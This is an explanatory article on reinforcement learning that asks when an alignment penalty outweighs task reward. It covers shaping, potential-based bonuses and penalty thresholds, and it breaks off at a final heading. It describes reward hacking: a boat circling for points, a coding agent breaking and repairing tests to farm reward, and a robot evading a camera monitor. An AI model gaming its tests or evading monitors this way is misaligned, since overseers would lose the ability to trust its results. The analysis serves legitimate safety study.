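# Whether an alignment training signal can reliably outweigh competing rewards and punishments

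## What it means for one training signal to outweigh another

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Engineers have long used the method for games, robots and control problems, and it is now also a standard stage in training chatbots and coding agents.

The score usually combines several kinds of feedback. A coding agent might gain points for passing tests and for giving answers that users like, and lose points for touching files outside its permissions. The *alignment signal* is the feedback that developers include to produce safe or intended behaviour. The *task reward* is the feedback that scores success at the assigned job. A *competing signal* is any reward or punishment that can encourage behaviour the alignment signal discourages. The task reward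 and user approval are often competing signals. Most of the time the signals agree, but when they conflict, developers want the alignment signal to outweigh the others. This can mean at least three things, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear how training works.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Training changes the *policy*, the rule a system uses to choose its actions or words. Lambert's (2025) textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The thermostat observes the room temperature, can turn the heater on or off, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm.

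One such attempt is a *rollout*, and the sum of the rewards over it is the *return*. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a 10-point penalty that arrives ten steps after the offence counts for only about 3.5 points at the time of the offence, so a smaller immediate reward can outweigh it. This effect is mostly absent from language-model training because, as Lambert explains, developers usually score the whole answer at once and set γ to 1.

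The step that turns scores into behaviour is the update. In the policy-gradient methods common for language models, the change to the system's parameters θ is proportional to

Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

The first factor, Ψ, measures how well the action turned out. The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in situation s. A positive Ψ makes the action more likely, and a negative Ψ makes it less likely. Many methods set Ψ to the *advantage*, which is how much better the action did than the average in that situation.

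The update uses only actions the system actually took, so it doesn't directly encourage or discourage actions the system never tries. Ψ is also a single number. If a rollout earned ten points for a delivery and lost four for a trespass, the update uses the total, six, and if that is above average, both the trespass and the delivery become more likely.

### How developers combine signals

The simplest way to combine rewards is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses this method for a system that must do a task and also obey norms. The task gets weight 1, compliance gets weight w, and the problem is to find a suitable w. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the usual expectation that a larger weight should give an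 objective more influence. This expectation can fail when the training code rescales the rewards.

Training on a weighted sum of rewards is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on one combined reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) concludes that, in theory, the weighted sum gains nothing over a single reward function. The learner does not distinguish the alignment term from the rest of the reward. Task reward can therefore offset the penalty for a violation, and the weights determine how much task reward that takes.

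A *penalty* is an amount that the training system subtracts from the total reward when a monitor records a violation. It is one more term in that total, but it is zero most of the time and depends entirely on the monitor detecting the violation. A *constraint* is a limit on some unwanted outcome that no amount of reward can justify exceeding. For example, a system might be trained to maximise deliveries subject to at most one trespass per thousand trips. In theory, reward can't be traded against violations beyond the limit. In practice, some methods enforce the limit by penalising the excess, which makes that trade possible again.

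Developers can also keep the signals apart and give each goal its own data. Lambert describes a type of recipe that spread in 2026, in which a developer trains several specialist "teacher" models, each on its own domain, and then trains one student model to absorb all their skills. The language model Kimi K3 used nine such specialists, while DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten. Developers then no longer have to weigh the goals against each other in a single formula, but the goals still conflict. When a request falls into two domains, such as a programming job that also calls for caution, the outcome depends on how the student combines what it learned from different teachers. The proportions of the data now partly determine the balance between goals that the formula's weights used to set.

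*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) has three steps in its standard version, which Lambert takes from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI published in 2022. Developers first fine-tune a language model on roughly 10,000 examples of questions with good answers. They then collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, for about 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's case, and train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. The reward model gives each answer a score, and only the differences between scores matter. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the language model answers more prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. To keep the model from changing too much, developers subtract from the score a penalty proportional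 to its distance from the model they started with. So even plain RLHF trains on a weighted sum of two signals, predicted human approval and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training on mathematics. Older methods train a second large model to estimate the average reward, which serves as the baseline for judging an answer. GRPO saves memory by instead sampling a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and comparing them with one another. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that reward. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens when tasks are much too easy or much too hard, or when a policy's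 answers have become too alike.

### Three senses of "outweigh"

For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 points per parcel. It can deliver four parcels an hour by road, or six by taking a shortcut through a forbidden yard once per parcel. A monitor deducts a fine for each crossing. Points are not discounted over time.

The alignment signal can outweigh the task reward *at the optimum*, meaning that the policy with the highest possible total score complies. With a fine of 3 points, the yard yields 6 × (10 − 3) = 42 points an hour and the road yields 40, so a perfect learner trespasses. With a fine of 4, the yard yields 36 and the road is best. Anyone who knows the scoring rule and what each route is worth can work this out without training anything. The fine needed depends on how much the shortcut earns.

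Even if a signal is large enough to make the compliant policy score highest, training may not reach that policy. Suppose the fine stays at 4 points, so that the road is the better route, but the robot starts with a habit of cutting through the yard. If all four rollouts in a GRPO group go through the yard, each returns 36 points and every advantage is zero, so the fine changes nothing even though the robot incurred it on every trip. Now suppose that one of the four takes the road. The robot has no practice there, misses a turn and delivers only three parcels, for 30 points. The group's mean is 34.5 and its sample standard deviation is 3, so the three yard runs get an advantage of +0.5 each and the road run gets −1.5. The update moves the robot away from compliance by making the road less likely, although a practised robot would earn 40 points there.

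Training a model to act safely runs into the ordinary problem of exploration. *AI Safety 101*, an introductory text, describes how many learners explore by acting at random and repeating whatever is rewarded. This works when rewards are frequent but fails in a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long, exact series of moves to reach a key. Some algorithms provably find the best policy in a finite problem, but the proofs assume unlimited exploration, which no real training run has.

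Finally, compliance may not hold *outside training*. Suppose the robot has learned to take the road, and every forbidden yard in training had a red gate. "Keep out of forbidden yards" and "keep away from red gates" then earn the same score in training, but a robot that has learned the rule about red gates will drive through a forbidden yard with a green gate.

Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a learned program competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training, and stresses that it can happen even when the designers' specification is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. The coin's position coincided with the end of the level during training, and the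 agent learned to go to the end of the level. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the failure requires either training environments that lack variety or a proxy for the goal that matches it in training but not afterwards. The red gates example meets both conditions.

A heavier fine would not help here. Once the robot avoids every red gate, no rollout incurs the fine, so its size no longer affects the updates. The robot learns nothing further about green gates, whether the fine is four points or four thousand.

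A robot can also fail in a new place because it has lost its competence, as when it stalls in confusion at an unfamiliar site. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats this as a separate fault, *capability misgeneralization*. Better planning should fix the stalling, but it could make the red-gate robot worse, since that robot would then plan more competently around the wrong rule. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that a wrong goal might be more dangerous than lost competence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

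### What "reliably" adds

A robot can comply even when the alignment signal has not outweighed the competing reward. With the 3-point fine, the yard route scores higher than the road, but a robot that has never found the gap in the fence will use the road and look perfectly safe. To support the claim that a signal *reliably* outweighs another, the result should therefore hold up under longer training, with a more capable learner and on new tasks.

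Longer training can give a system the practice it needs to learn the intended behaviour, but it can also lead the system to discover an undesirable behaviour that scores well. *AI Safety 101* warns that better exploration makes this discovery more likely, and that in some cases a moderate increase in optimisation drastically increases the undesirable behaviour. A finding from a short run is therefore weak evidence about a long one. The amount of reinforcement learning is also growing. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, used 147,000 hours of processor time for this stage, about 5% of what its base model had needed. By 2026, a single experimental run could use 10,000 to 100,000 hours.

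Greater capability can change which route earns more. If the robot learns to carry two parcels per trip on either route and the fine stays at 4 points per crossing, the yard earns 6 × (20 − 4) = 96 points an hour and the road earns 80. The fine that was once sufficient no longer is. A new task can have the same effect, and may also bring green gates. If urgent parcels earn 30 points each and the robot carries one at a time, the yard earns 156 points an hour and the road earns 120.

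### Outweighed signals and mistaken ones

In all of these cases, the fine was based on the right thing. Suppose instead that the monitor is a camera at the gate, and the robot learns to push through the hedge. This takes a little longer, so the robot delivers five parcels an hour, but the camera records no violation and the return is 50 points. Taking the road still returns 40. The robot is still trespassing, but the alignment signal never penalized it for doing so, so the task reward did not outweigh that signal.

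The remedy depends on the cause. If the log shows the violations and the fines, and the total is still higher than for lawful conduct, the signal is outweighed and a larger weight may help. If the log shows no violations but the robot is covered in leaves, the measurement is at fault because it missed the robot going through the hedge. Raising the fine then does nothing to deter the robot from using the hedge, and it makes the gate, where the camera would have caught the robot, even less attractive than the hedge.

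*Reward misspecification* means rewarding the wrong thing. It can lead to *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Safety 101* retells the story of a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. A bigger bonus would not have produced usable nails under either rule. The same text adds that reward hacking can also result from a faulty implementation of a well-chosen reward.

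This distinction is harder to draw for language models than for the robot. The reward model in RLHF is a prediction of what people prefer, and in Lambert's account it is at best a proxy. The alignment signal is therefore likely to be somewhat mistaken even where it is strong enough, and making it stronger also strengthens its errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that misspecification and misgeneralization can also occur together. For example, a developer who adds a second camera to watch the hedge may still have a robot that has learned only about red gates.

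## A learning cyclist that rode in circles, and bonuses that cannot change the goal

Some rewards that compete with a main objective are only hints that a developer adds so that the system learns the objective faster. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a well-known early example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a target 1,000 metres away.

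### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing half of the work. At every time step the program received the bicycle's lean, how the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight to one side. Its only feedback was a punishment each time the bicycle fell, after which it started again from the same place. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. On average over 40 learners, the program fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds, at which point the researchers stopped the training.

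Randløv sees it as an advantage of the method that a trainer needn't know the right action in any situation and only has to specify which states are good and which to avoid. But reaching a target is harder to learn this way than balancing, because a fall soon follows a mistake, whereas a beginner that steers at random will almost never reach a point a kilometre away.

The usual remedy is *shaping*, which means rewarding steps toward the desired behaviour before the learner can do all of it. The term comes from experimental psychology, where B. F. Skinner found that he had to reward any movement toward a lever to train a rat to push it. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm tried this on the bicycle. They rewarded progress toward the target, and the program learned to ride in a loop and collect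 the bonus forever.

A loop takes the bicycle away from the target as much as toward it, so circling could yield a net reward only because riding away lost less reward than riding toward the target gained. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the combined task with one network for balance and another for steering. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe them as trying to separate the extra reward from the base task.

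OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had used it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the race. The trained boat instead circled in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets just after they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

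DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. That description fits the bicycle better. The bicycle's bonus was added to a task with its own goal, and it outweighed that goal. According to OpenAI, the boat's score was the whole reward, and it didn't directly reward progress around the course. The boat is therefore a case of misspecification, because there was no reward for racing that could have been given more weight.

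Both cases are old, and learned controllers have since balanced real bicycles. The models developers train today are far larger than either program, but the arithmetic that rewarded riding in circles still applies to them.

### Why a lap can beat arriving

Suppose a one-way track has four points, A, B, C and D, which are respectively three, two, one and two steps from a goal. A rider starts at A and goes to B and then C. From C it can enter the goal, which ends the run and earns 10 points, or continue through D back to A. The designer adds a bonus of 1 point for every step that brings the rider closer to the goal, and nothing for steps away.

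One lap takes four steps and earns 2 points, for A to B and B to C. Riding straight to the goal earns three bonuses and the prize. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the two plans are worth

- straight to the goal: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² × (1 + 10) = 12.8
- laps forever: (1 + 0.99) / (1 − 0.99⁴) = 50.5

A perfect learner therefore never arrives. To make arriving the better plan, the designer would have to raise the prize above 48.5 points. If γ is 0.999, so that the learner gives more weight to the distant future, the prize must exceed 498.5. No single prize is large enough for every discount factor.

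Harutyunyan and colleagues tested whether a learner finds such loops. Their agent started in one corner of a 20-by-20 grid and earned a reward for reaching the opposite corner, with up to 10,000 steps per attempt. They added a bonus of 1 for each move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Over 50 independent runs of 100 attempts each, the agent with this bonus got worse over time as it discovered it could collect the bonus repeatedly without reaching the goal.

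Subtracting 1 point for every step away from the goal doesn't fully fix this when rewards are discounted. A lap earns two points and loses two, but they don't quite cancel because each bonus comes two steps before the penalty that should offset it. Endless laps still net about 1 point, while the direct trip collects 2.97. The difference favours the goal in this example, but it could favour the wrong plan in another environment.

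### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that removes the difference completely. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can express how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding this bonus to any reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chose for Φ.

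The proof adds up the bonuses over a run, discounting each one by the time at which it arrives:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, all that remains is

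γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run continues indefinitely, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore add the same amount to the return of every policy that starts from s₀, so the policy that was best before is still best. This also holds when chance affects the outcome, because the total is the same for every possible sequence of states from s₀ and therefore also on average.

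On the track, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal: −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C, −2 at D and 0 at the goal. The bonuses then come to:

| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 1.02 |
| B to C | 1 | 1.01 |
| C to D | 0 | −0.98 |
| D to A | 0 | −0.97 |
| C to goal | 1 | 1.00 |

The rider still gets about a point for each step closer, so the hint is as informative as before. But the discounted bonuses now add up to exactly 3 points on both the direct trip and endless laps. With the 10-point prize for arrival, the direct trip is worth 12.8 points and the laps are worth 3. Even a 1-point prize would make arriving the better plan.

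Potentials also fit Randløv's idea that a trainer should only need to specify which states are good. The simple bonus rewarded moves, which a rider can repeat. With a potential, the trainer rates each state and the rider's bonus is the change in rating, so the rider loses what it gained if it returns to a lower-rated state.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is harmless too, but that adds no hint.)

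Despite the converse, other bonuses can still be safe in particular environments. If the track had no road from C to D, the simple bonus would be safe, because the rider could collect it only on the way to the goal. But a designer can't rule out a loop without knowing whether such a road exists. Knowing the environment gives the designer more options, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a particular task.

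A bonus can also change the optimal behaviour without doing much visible harm. In another experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart and gave it a simple bonus for pushing the cart toward the side on which the pole leaned. This agent did better than the one on the grid because its task was to keep going for as long as possible, and an endless loop is a good way to do that. But a perfectly upright pole earned no bonus, so the ideal behaviour in the original task was no longer ideal in the modified one.

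Converting a hint into a potential takes some work. Ng and colleagues give methods for hints based on distance or on subgoals. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to automate the conversion for arbitrary advice by having the agent learn suitable potentials during training. On the grid, their agent learned considerably faster than one without advice. Their theoretical claim is more doubtful. They argue that, once the potentials have settled, the converted bonus equals the original advice on average and still leaves the best policy unchanged. But the original advice let the agent gain reward by going in circles, and a bonus that fully reproduced it should do the same.

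### What happens when a run ends

When a run stops after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero. If two policies end in states with different potentials, the bonuses change their total rewards by different amounts, and the guarantee fails. Setting the potential of every final state to zero, including those that end a run in failure, fixes this.

Suppose a rider on the track only has to stay upright, with a penalty of 1 point for falling and no other reward. The rider gets the best possible return, 0, by never falling. The designer adds a potential that counts steps gained toward the goal, 0 at A, 1 at B and 2 at C, but forgets to reset it when the rider falls. A rider that goes to C and falls there keeps a bonus worth 0.99³ × 2 = 1.94 points and loses 0.98 points to the discounted penalty, so it scores 0.96 points more than if it had stayed upright. If the designer sets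 the potential of the fallen state to zero, the rider loses the bonus when it falls, and only the penalty remains.

This condition can look odd to a designer because even the goal must have zero potential. A final state may deserve a high rating, but the reward for reaching it has to come from the main objective.

### An alignment signal in this form can't win

The theorem implies that if every side reward is potential-based, the side rewards cannot override the main objective at the optimum, however large or numerous they are. A developer can then make the safe behaviour itself the main objective and use the side rewards only to help the learner find it.

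By the same theorem, an alignment signal added as one of these side rewards cannot change which plan is best. Before any fines, the delivery robot earns 60 points an hour by crossing a forbidden yard and 40 by road. If the developer gives the yard a potential of −100 and everywhere else a potential of 0, then without discounting, the robot loses 100 points when it enters the yard and gains 100 when it leaves. These cancel, so trespassing is still the best plan. A potential of −1,000,000 would not change this, because the gain on leaving would grow as much as the loss on entering.

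Such a signal can still change the course of learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers learners that keep a running estimate, or Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. It proves that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without bonuses whose initial Q-values include the potentials. For a broad class of policies, the two also behave identically. The bonus therefore works like a different first guess, which experience then corrects. Learning is faster if the guess is good and can be slower if it is bad.

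The delivery robot would start out with a low estimate of the yard's value and might avoid the yard for a long time. But as the robot explored, it would learn that it delivers more parcels by crossing the yard, and its compliance would end as the initial estimate lost its effect.

Potential-based bonuses can be useful for safety when something else has already made the safe policy best. The 4-point fine made the road the robot's better route, but its first, unpractised attempt at the road scored below the yard runs. Potential-based points for partial progress along the road could help the robot learn that route without changing which route is best.

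### Why rewards for language models rarely have this form

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so its state is the prompt plus the text so far. Because the text only grows, a model writing a single answer can't return to an earlier state and collect a bonus again. The telescoping sum still applies. If γ is 1, as is usual for language models, and finished answers have a potential of zero, the bonuses over a whole answer always add up to −Φ(prompt), so every answer to the same prompt gets the same total.

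Most side rewards for language models are meant to give some answers higher totals than others. Examples include rewards for a friendly tone, a particular format or a short answer, and penalties for unsafe content. Even the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model is meant to change which answers the model ends up preferring. None of these would have its intended effect if it were potential-based.

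Potential-based bonuses also have little effect under the usual way of scoring answers. In GRPO, each answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. If the trainer adds the same −Φ(prompt) to every reward, the group's mean shifts equally and the advantages don't change. A potential-based bonus can affect training only if the trainer gives credit to individual steps within an answer or a task.

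The cyclist's loop arises more naturally in agents that work through long tasks, because their environment can return to an earlier state even though their text can't. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point whenever a failing test starts to pass. It can keep earning points by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same test. If the potential is the number of passing tests, the agent loses a point when it breaks a test and regains it when it repairs the test, so the loop earns nothing. The trainer must also subtract the potential of the final state at the end of the task. An agent that finishes with ten passing tests then loses 10 points on the last step, leaving only the task reward for the finished work. A trainer who skips that deduction adds a lasting reward for passing tests. This reward may be sensible, but it becomes part of the objective and can compete with the alignment signal.

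Similarly, a large enough safety penalty can change which behaviour scores best, but only if the agent doesn't get the points back after the violation.

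## How large a penalty has to be

If an agent can't win a penalty back, the penalty changes its preferred action only when it exceeds the extra reward from the violation. For the delivery robot, crossing the forbidden yard earns 20 points an hour more than taking the road. At six crossings an hour, that is 3.33 points per crossing, so a 4-point fine was enough and a 3-point fine wasn't.

### Missed violations

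Suppose the camera catches each crossing only with probability p. A fine of F then costs the robot p × F per crossing on average. If g is the extra reward from the violation, the fine must satisfy

F > g / p

A camera that detects one crossing in ten raises the threshold from 3.33 to 33.3 points, and one that detects one in a hundred raises it to 333. Confiscating the gain g on top of the fine makes little difference when detection is rare. With confiscation, the robot keeps g only when the camera misses the crossing, so the threshold is g(1 − p)/p, which is still 30 points at one in ten. A developer can't estimate p from the camera's log, because missed crossings leave no entry. That takes an independent check, such as driving through the yard on purpose and counting how often the camera detects it.

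The effect of a penalty depends on both its weight and the size of the cost that the weight multiplies. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent explores an environment with holes. When the researchers lowered the recorded cost of falling into a hole, they needed a larger penalty weight to get similar behaviour.

The size of penalty needed also depends on the penalty's shape. Suppose a robot gains 10 points for every km/h by which it exceeds a speed limit. If the penalty is ρ points per km/h of excess, the robot does best to obey the limit once ρ is above 10. If the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess, the robot does best to exceed the limit by 5/ρ km/h, so it always speeds slightly. Even with ρ at 100, it gains by driving 0.05 km/h too fast, because a squared penalty is almost zero for a tiny violation.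 *CSPO* (2026) gives the general rule that a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically needs an infinite weight to reproduce a limit exactly, while a finite weight can suffice only for certain penalties with a sharp corner at the limit, and under further conditions.

### Harm that arrives late

A mistake can make harm unavoidable well before the harm occurs. A car, for example, may be travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state *irrecoverable*, meaning that every possible sequence of actions from it leads to a safety violation. In their setting, an engineer lists the violations but doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states.

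The analysis assumes that harm follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state, and that actions have no random effects. Once a violation occurs, the agent stays in the unsafe state permanently and loses C points per step. On each ordinary step, it earns between r_min and r_max. The analysis finds a sufficient C by comparing the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one.

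After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H steps and then pay C on every later step. With discounting, this is worth

[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least r_min per step, which is worth

r_min / (1 − γ)

The second must be larger than the first. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max − γᴴ(r_max + C) < r_min

and solving for C gives

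C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the thresholds are:

| Steps before harm (H) | Discount on the harm (γᴴ) | Penalty per step must exceed | Same penalty as one lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 151 | 15,120 |

A penalty of only 0.11 is enough in the first row because it goes on for ever and the agent also gives up all future reward. For comparison, the most an agent could ever earn from the task is 100 points. In the last row, discounting removes more than 99% of the penalty's weight before it arrives, so the penalty has to be enormous. Because the penalty goes on for ever, a learner that discounts less needs a much smaller one. With γ at 0.999, the threshold for 500 steps falls to 0.65. Patience had the opposite effect in the bicycle example, where the rewards for circling went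 on for ever, so a more patient learner needed a bigger prize.

Thomas and colleagues built a learner around this formula. It trains a model of its environment, simulates ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the rewards it has seen. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. Its returns were similar to or better than those of several other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. But the formal guarantee assumes that the learner plans for the worst outcome its model allows, so it doesn't cover the version they tested, which averaged over the model's predictions. Averaging worked better in the experiments, probably because worst-case planning was too conservative and harmed exploration.

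Another way to deal with the delay is to penalise the agent before the harm occurs. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, train a classifier to predict the probability that an action will lead to an unsafe state, and subtract λ times that probability from the reward at every step. Their lower bound on λ assumes that the predicted risk rises steadily as harm approaches. If the risk rises from zero over 500 steps and the developer counts anything above 50% as dangerous, λ must exceed about 27, with the same rewards and discount factor as in the table. This is far less than 151 per step for ever, but it depends on a classifier that can detect danger hundreds of steps ahead.

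### Limits that no penalty removes

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves more generally that, in control problems, the optimal controllers under any large enough penalty are safe and perform the original task as well as any safe controller can. The proof relies on the set of states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. If the penalty gives every state outside that set a lower value than the states inside it, an optimal controller never leaves the set.

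Raising the penalty doesn't help if a developer sets a limit that no policy can satisfy. *The Weakest Link* (2026), on training language models under a worst-case limit, considers what happens as the penalty grows without bound. If at least one policy can satisfy the limit with a finite expected return, the best policy complies almost surely. If none can, every policy incurs an infinite penalty, so the penalty no longer favours one over another.

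Deliberate randomness is another obstacle. Many training methods give the agent a bonus for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring. An agent trained this way gives every action some probability. In a single choice between two actions, with a bonus weight of 1, the agent still picks the worse action about 0.7% of the time when that action is worth 5 points less. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that in this setting a large enough penalty can make violations as unlikely as the developer wishes, but can't rule them out entirely.

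The threshold is harder to find when the environment is random. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension in which a safe action has a probability below p of ever leading to harm, and an unsafe action has a probability of at least q of causing harm within H steps. Their formula for C divides by qγᴴ − p, so it works only if qγᴴ is larger than p. But they also note that q can't exceed p, which makes the difference always negative, so the extension as written gives no usable threshold. It would need a clearer gap between the risks of unsafe and safe actions, because a penalty deters an action only to the extent that choosing another lowers the chance of incurring the penalty.

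### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) account for this gap. Their *Minmax penalty* is the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe, whatever rewards the task gives. Their setting has no discounting, and every run ends in either a safe or an unsafe final state. They define a policy as safe if, from every starting state, no other policy that finishes the run has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. A safe policy may therefore still carry some risk, since even the most careful route across ice can end in a fall.

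Their small worked example has a start, a halfway point, a goal and an unsafe state next to the start. The agent loses 1 point for each move. When outcomes aren't random, one action leads to the halfway point and then to the goal, losing 2 points in total. The other leads straight to the unsafe state. If the agent loses only 1 point by entering that state, its best choice is to go there and end the run early. If it would lose more than 2, the goal is the better choice.

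They then add chance. With probability p, each action at the start has the other action's effect, and an agent at the halfway point fails to move. The paper's formula for the penalty, written here as a positive number, is

(R_max − R_min) × D / K

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. D, the *diameter*, is the longest time that a run can take on average, from any state and under any policy that eventually finishes. K, the *controllability*, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For each pair of policies, the researchers find the state in which the two differ most in their probability of ending safely, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. (The paper writes it as C.)

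This has the same form as g / p. Violating can gain the agent at most about (R_max − R_min) × D, and complying reduces its chance of paying the penalty by at least K. In the example, D is 2 and K is 1 − 2p, as long as p is below one half. The exact threshold is also easy to calculate for such a small environment, by comparing the average returns of the two actions:

| Chance of a slip (p) | Controllability (K) | Penalty from the formula | Exact threshold |
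|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2.67 |

The formula always gives a large enough penalty here, but it overestimates the penalty needed by more as slips become more likely. Slips make the safe action less effective at avoiding the penalty and the unsafe action less effective at ending the run early, but the formula includes only the first effect. At p = 0.5 the two actions do the same thing, so no penalty can help.

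*ROSARL* (2023) claimed that any penalty below the value given by its formula would make the best policy unsafe. Its own example contradicts this, because at p = 0.25 a penalty of 3 is already enough. A later poster of the same name by Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) makes the weaker claim that diameter and controllability only give bounds on the Minmax penalty. It adds that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large environment.

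### Learning the penalty during training

An agent can't measure D and K directly without considering every policy, so the *ROSARL* algorithm instead tracks V_min and V_max, the lowest and highest among the state values the agent has estimated and the rewards it has seen so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with V_min − V_max. This treats K as 1, as if no chance were involved. But if slips cause accidents, the penalties lower V_min, which makes the next penalty larger.

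Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested this on a grid with lava. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. They averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 attempts each. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5 points, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones lengthened training. The learned penalty balanced safety and training time well, and it grew when the researchers made random actions more frequent.

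A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals on a plane while avoiding hazards. A run lasted up to 1,000 steps, and a collision ended it with a reward of −1. The researchers compared a standard learning algorithm, the same algorithm with the Minmax penalty, and two methods that try to keep collisions within a limit. They set that limit to zero, the best value they found, and repeated the experiment ten times. The three methods without the Minmax penalty earned high returns but kept crashing, often after short, risky runs. The Minmax learner crashed far less often and still reached goals, but its returns were lower.

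For the standard algorithm, this suggests that a penalty of 1 was too small, as the threshold argument predicts. It is weaker evidence against limits in general, because the tests cover only two such methods on one kind of robot, and a limit of zero leaves them no room for an occasional accident while they learn. The later paper *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same basic rule and uses the difference between the highest and lowest estimated state values as the penalty. The approach appeals to developers because it adds no settings to tune.

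### Why an enormous penalty isn't free

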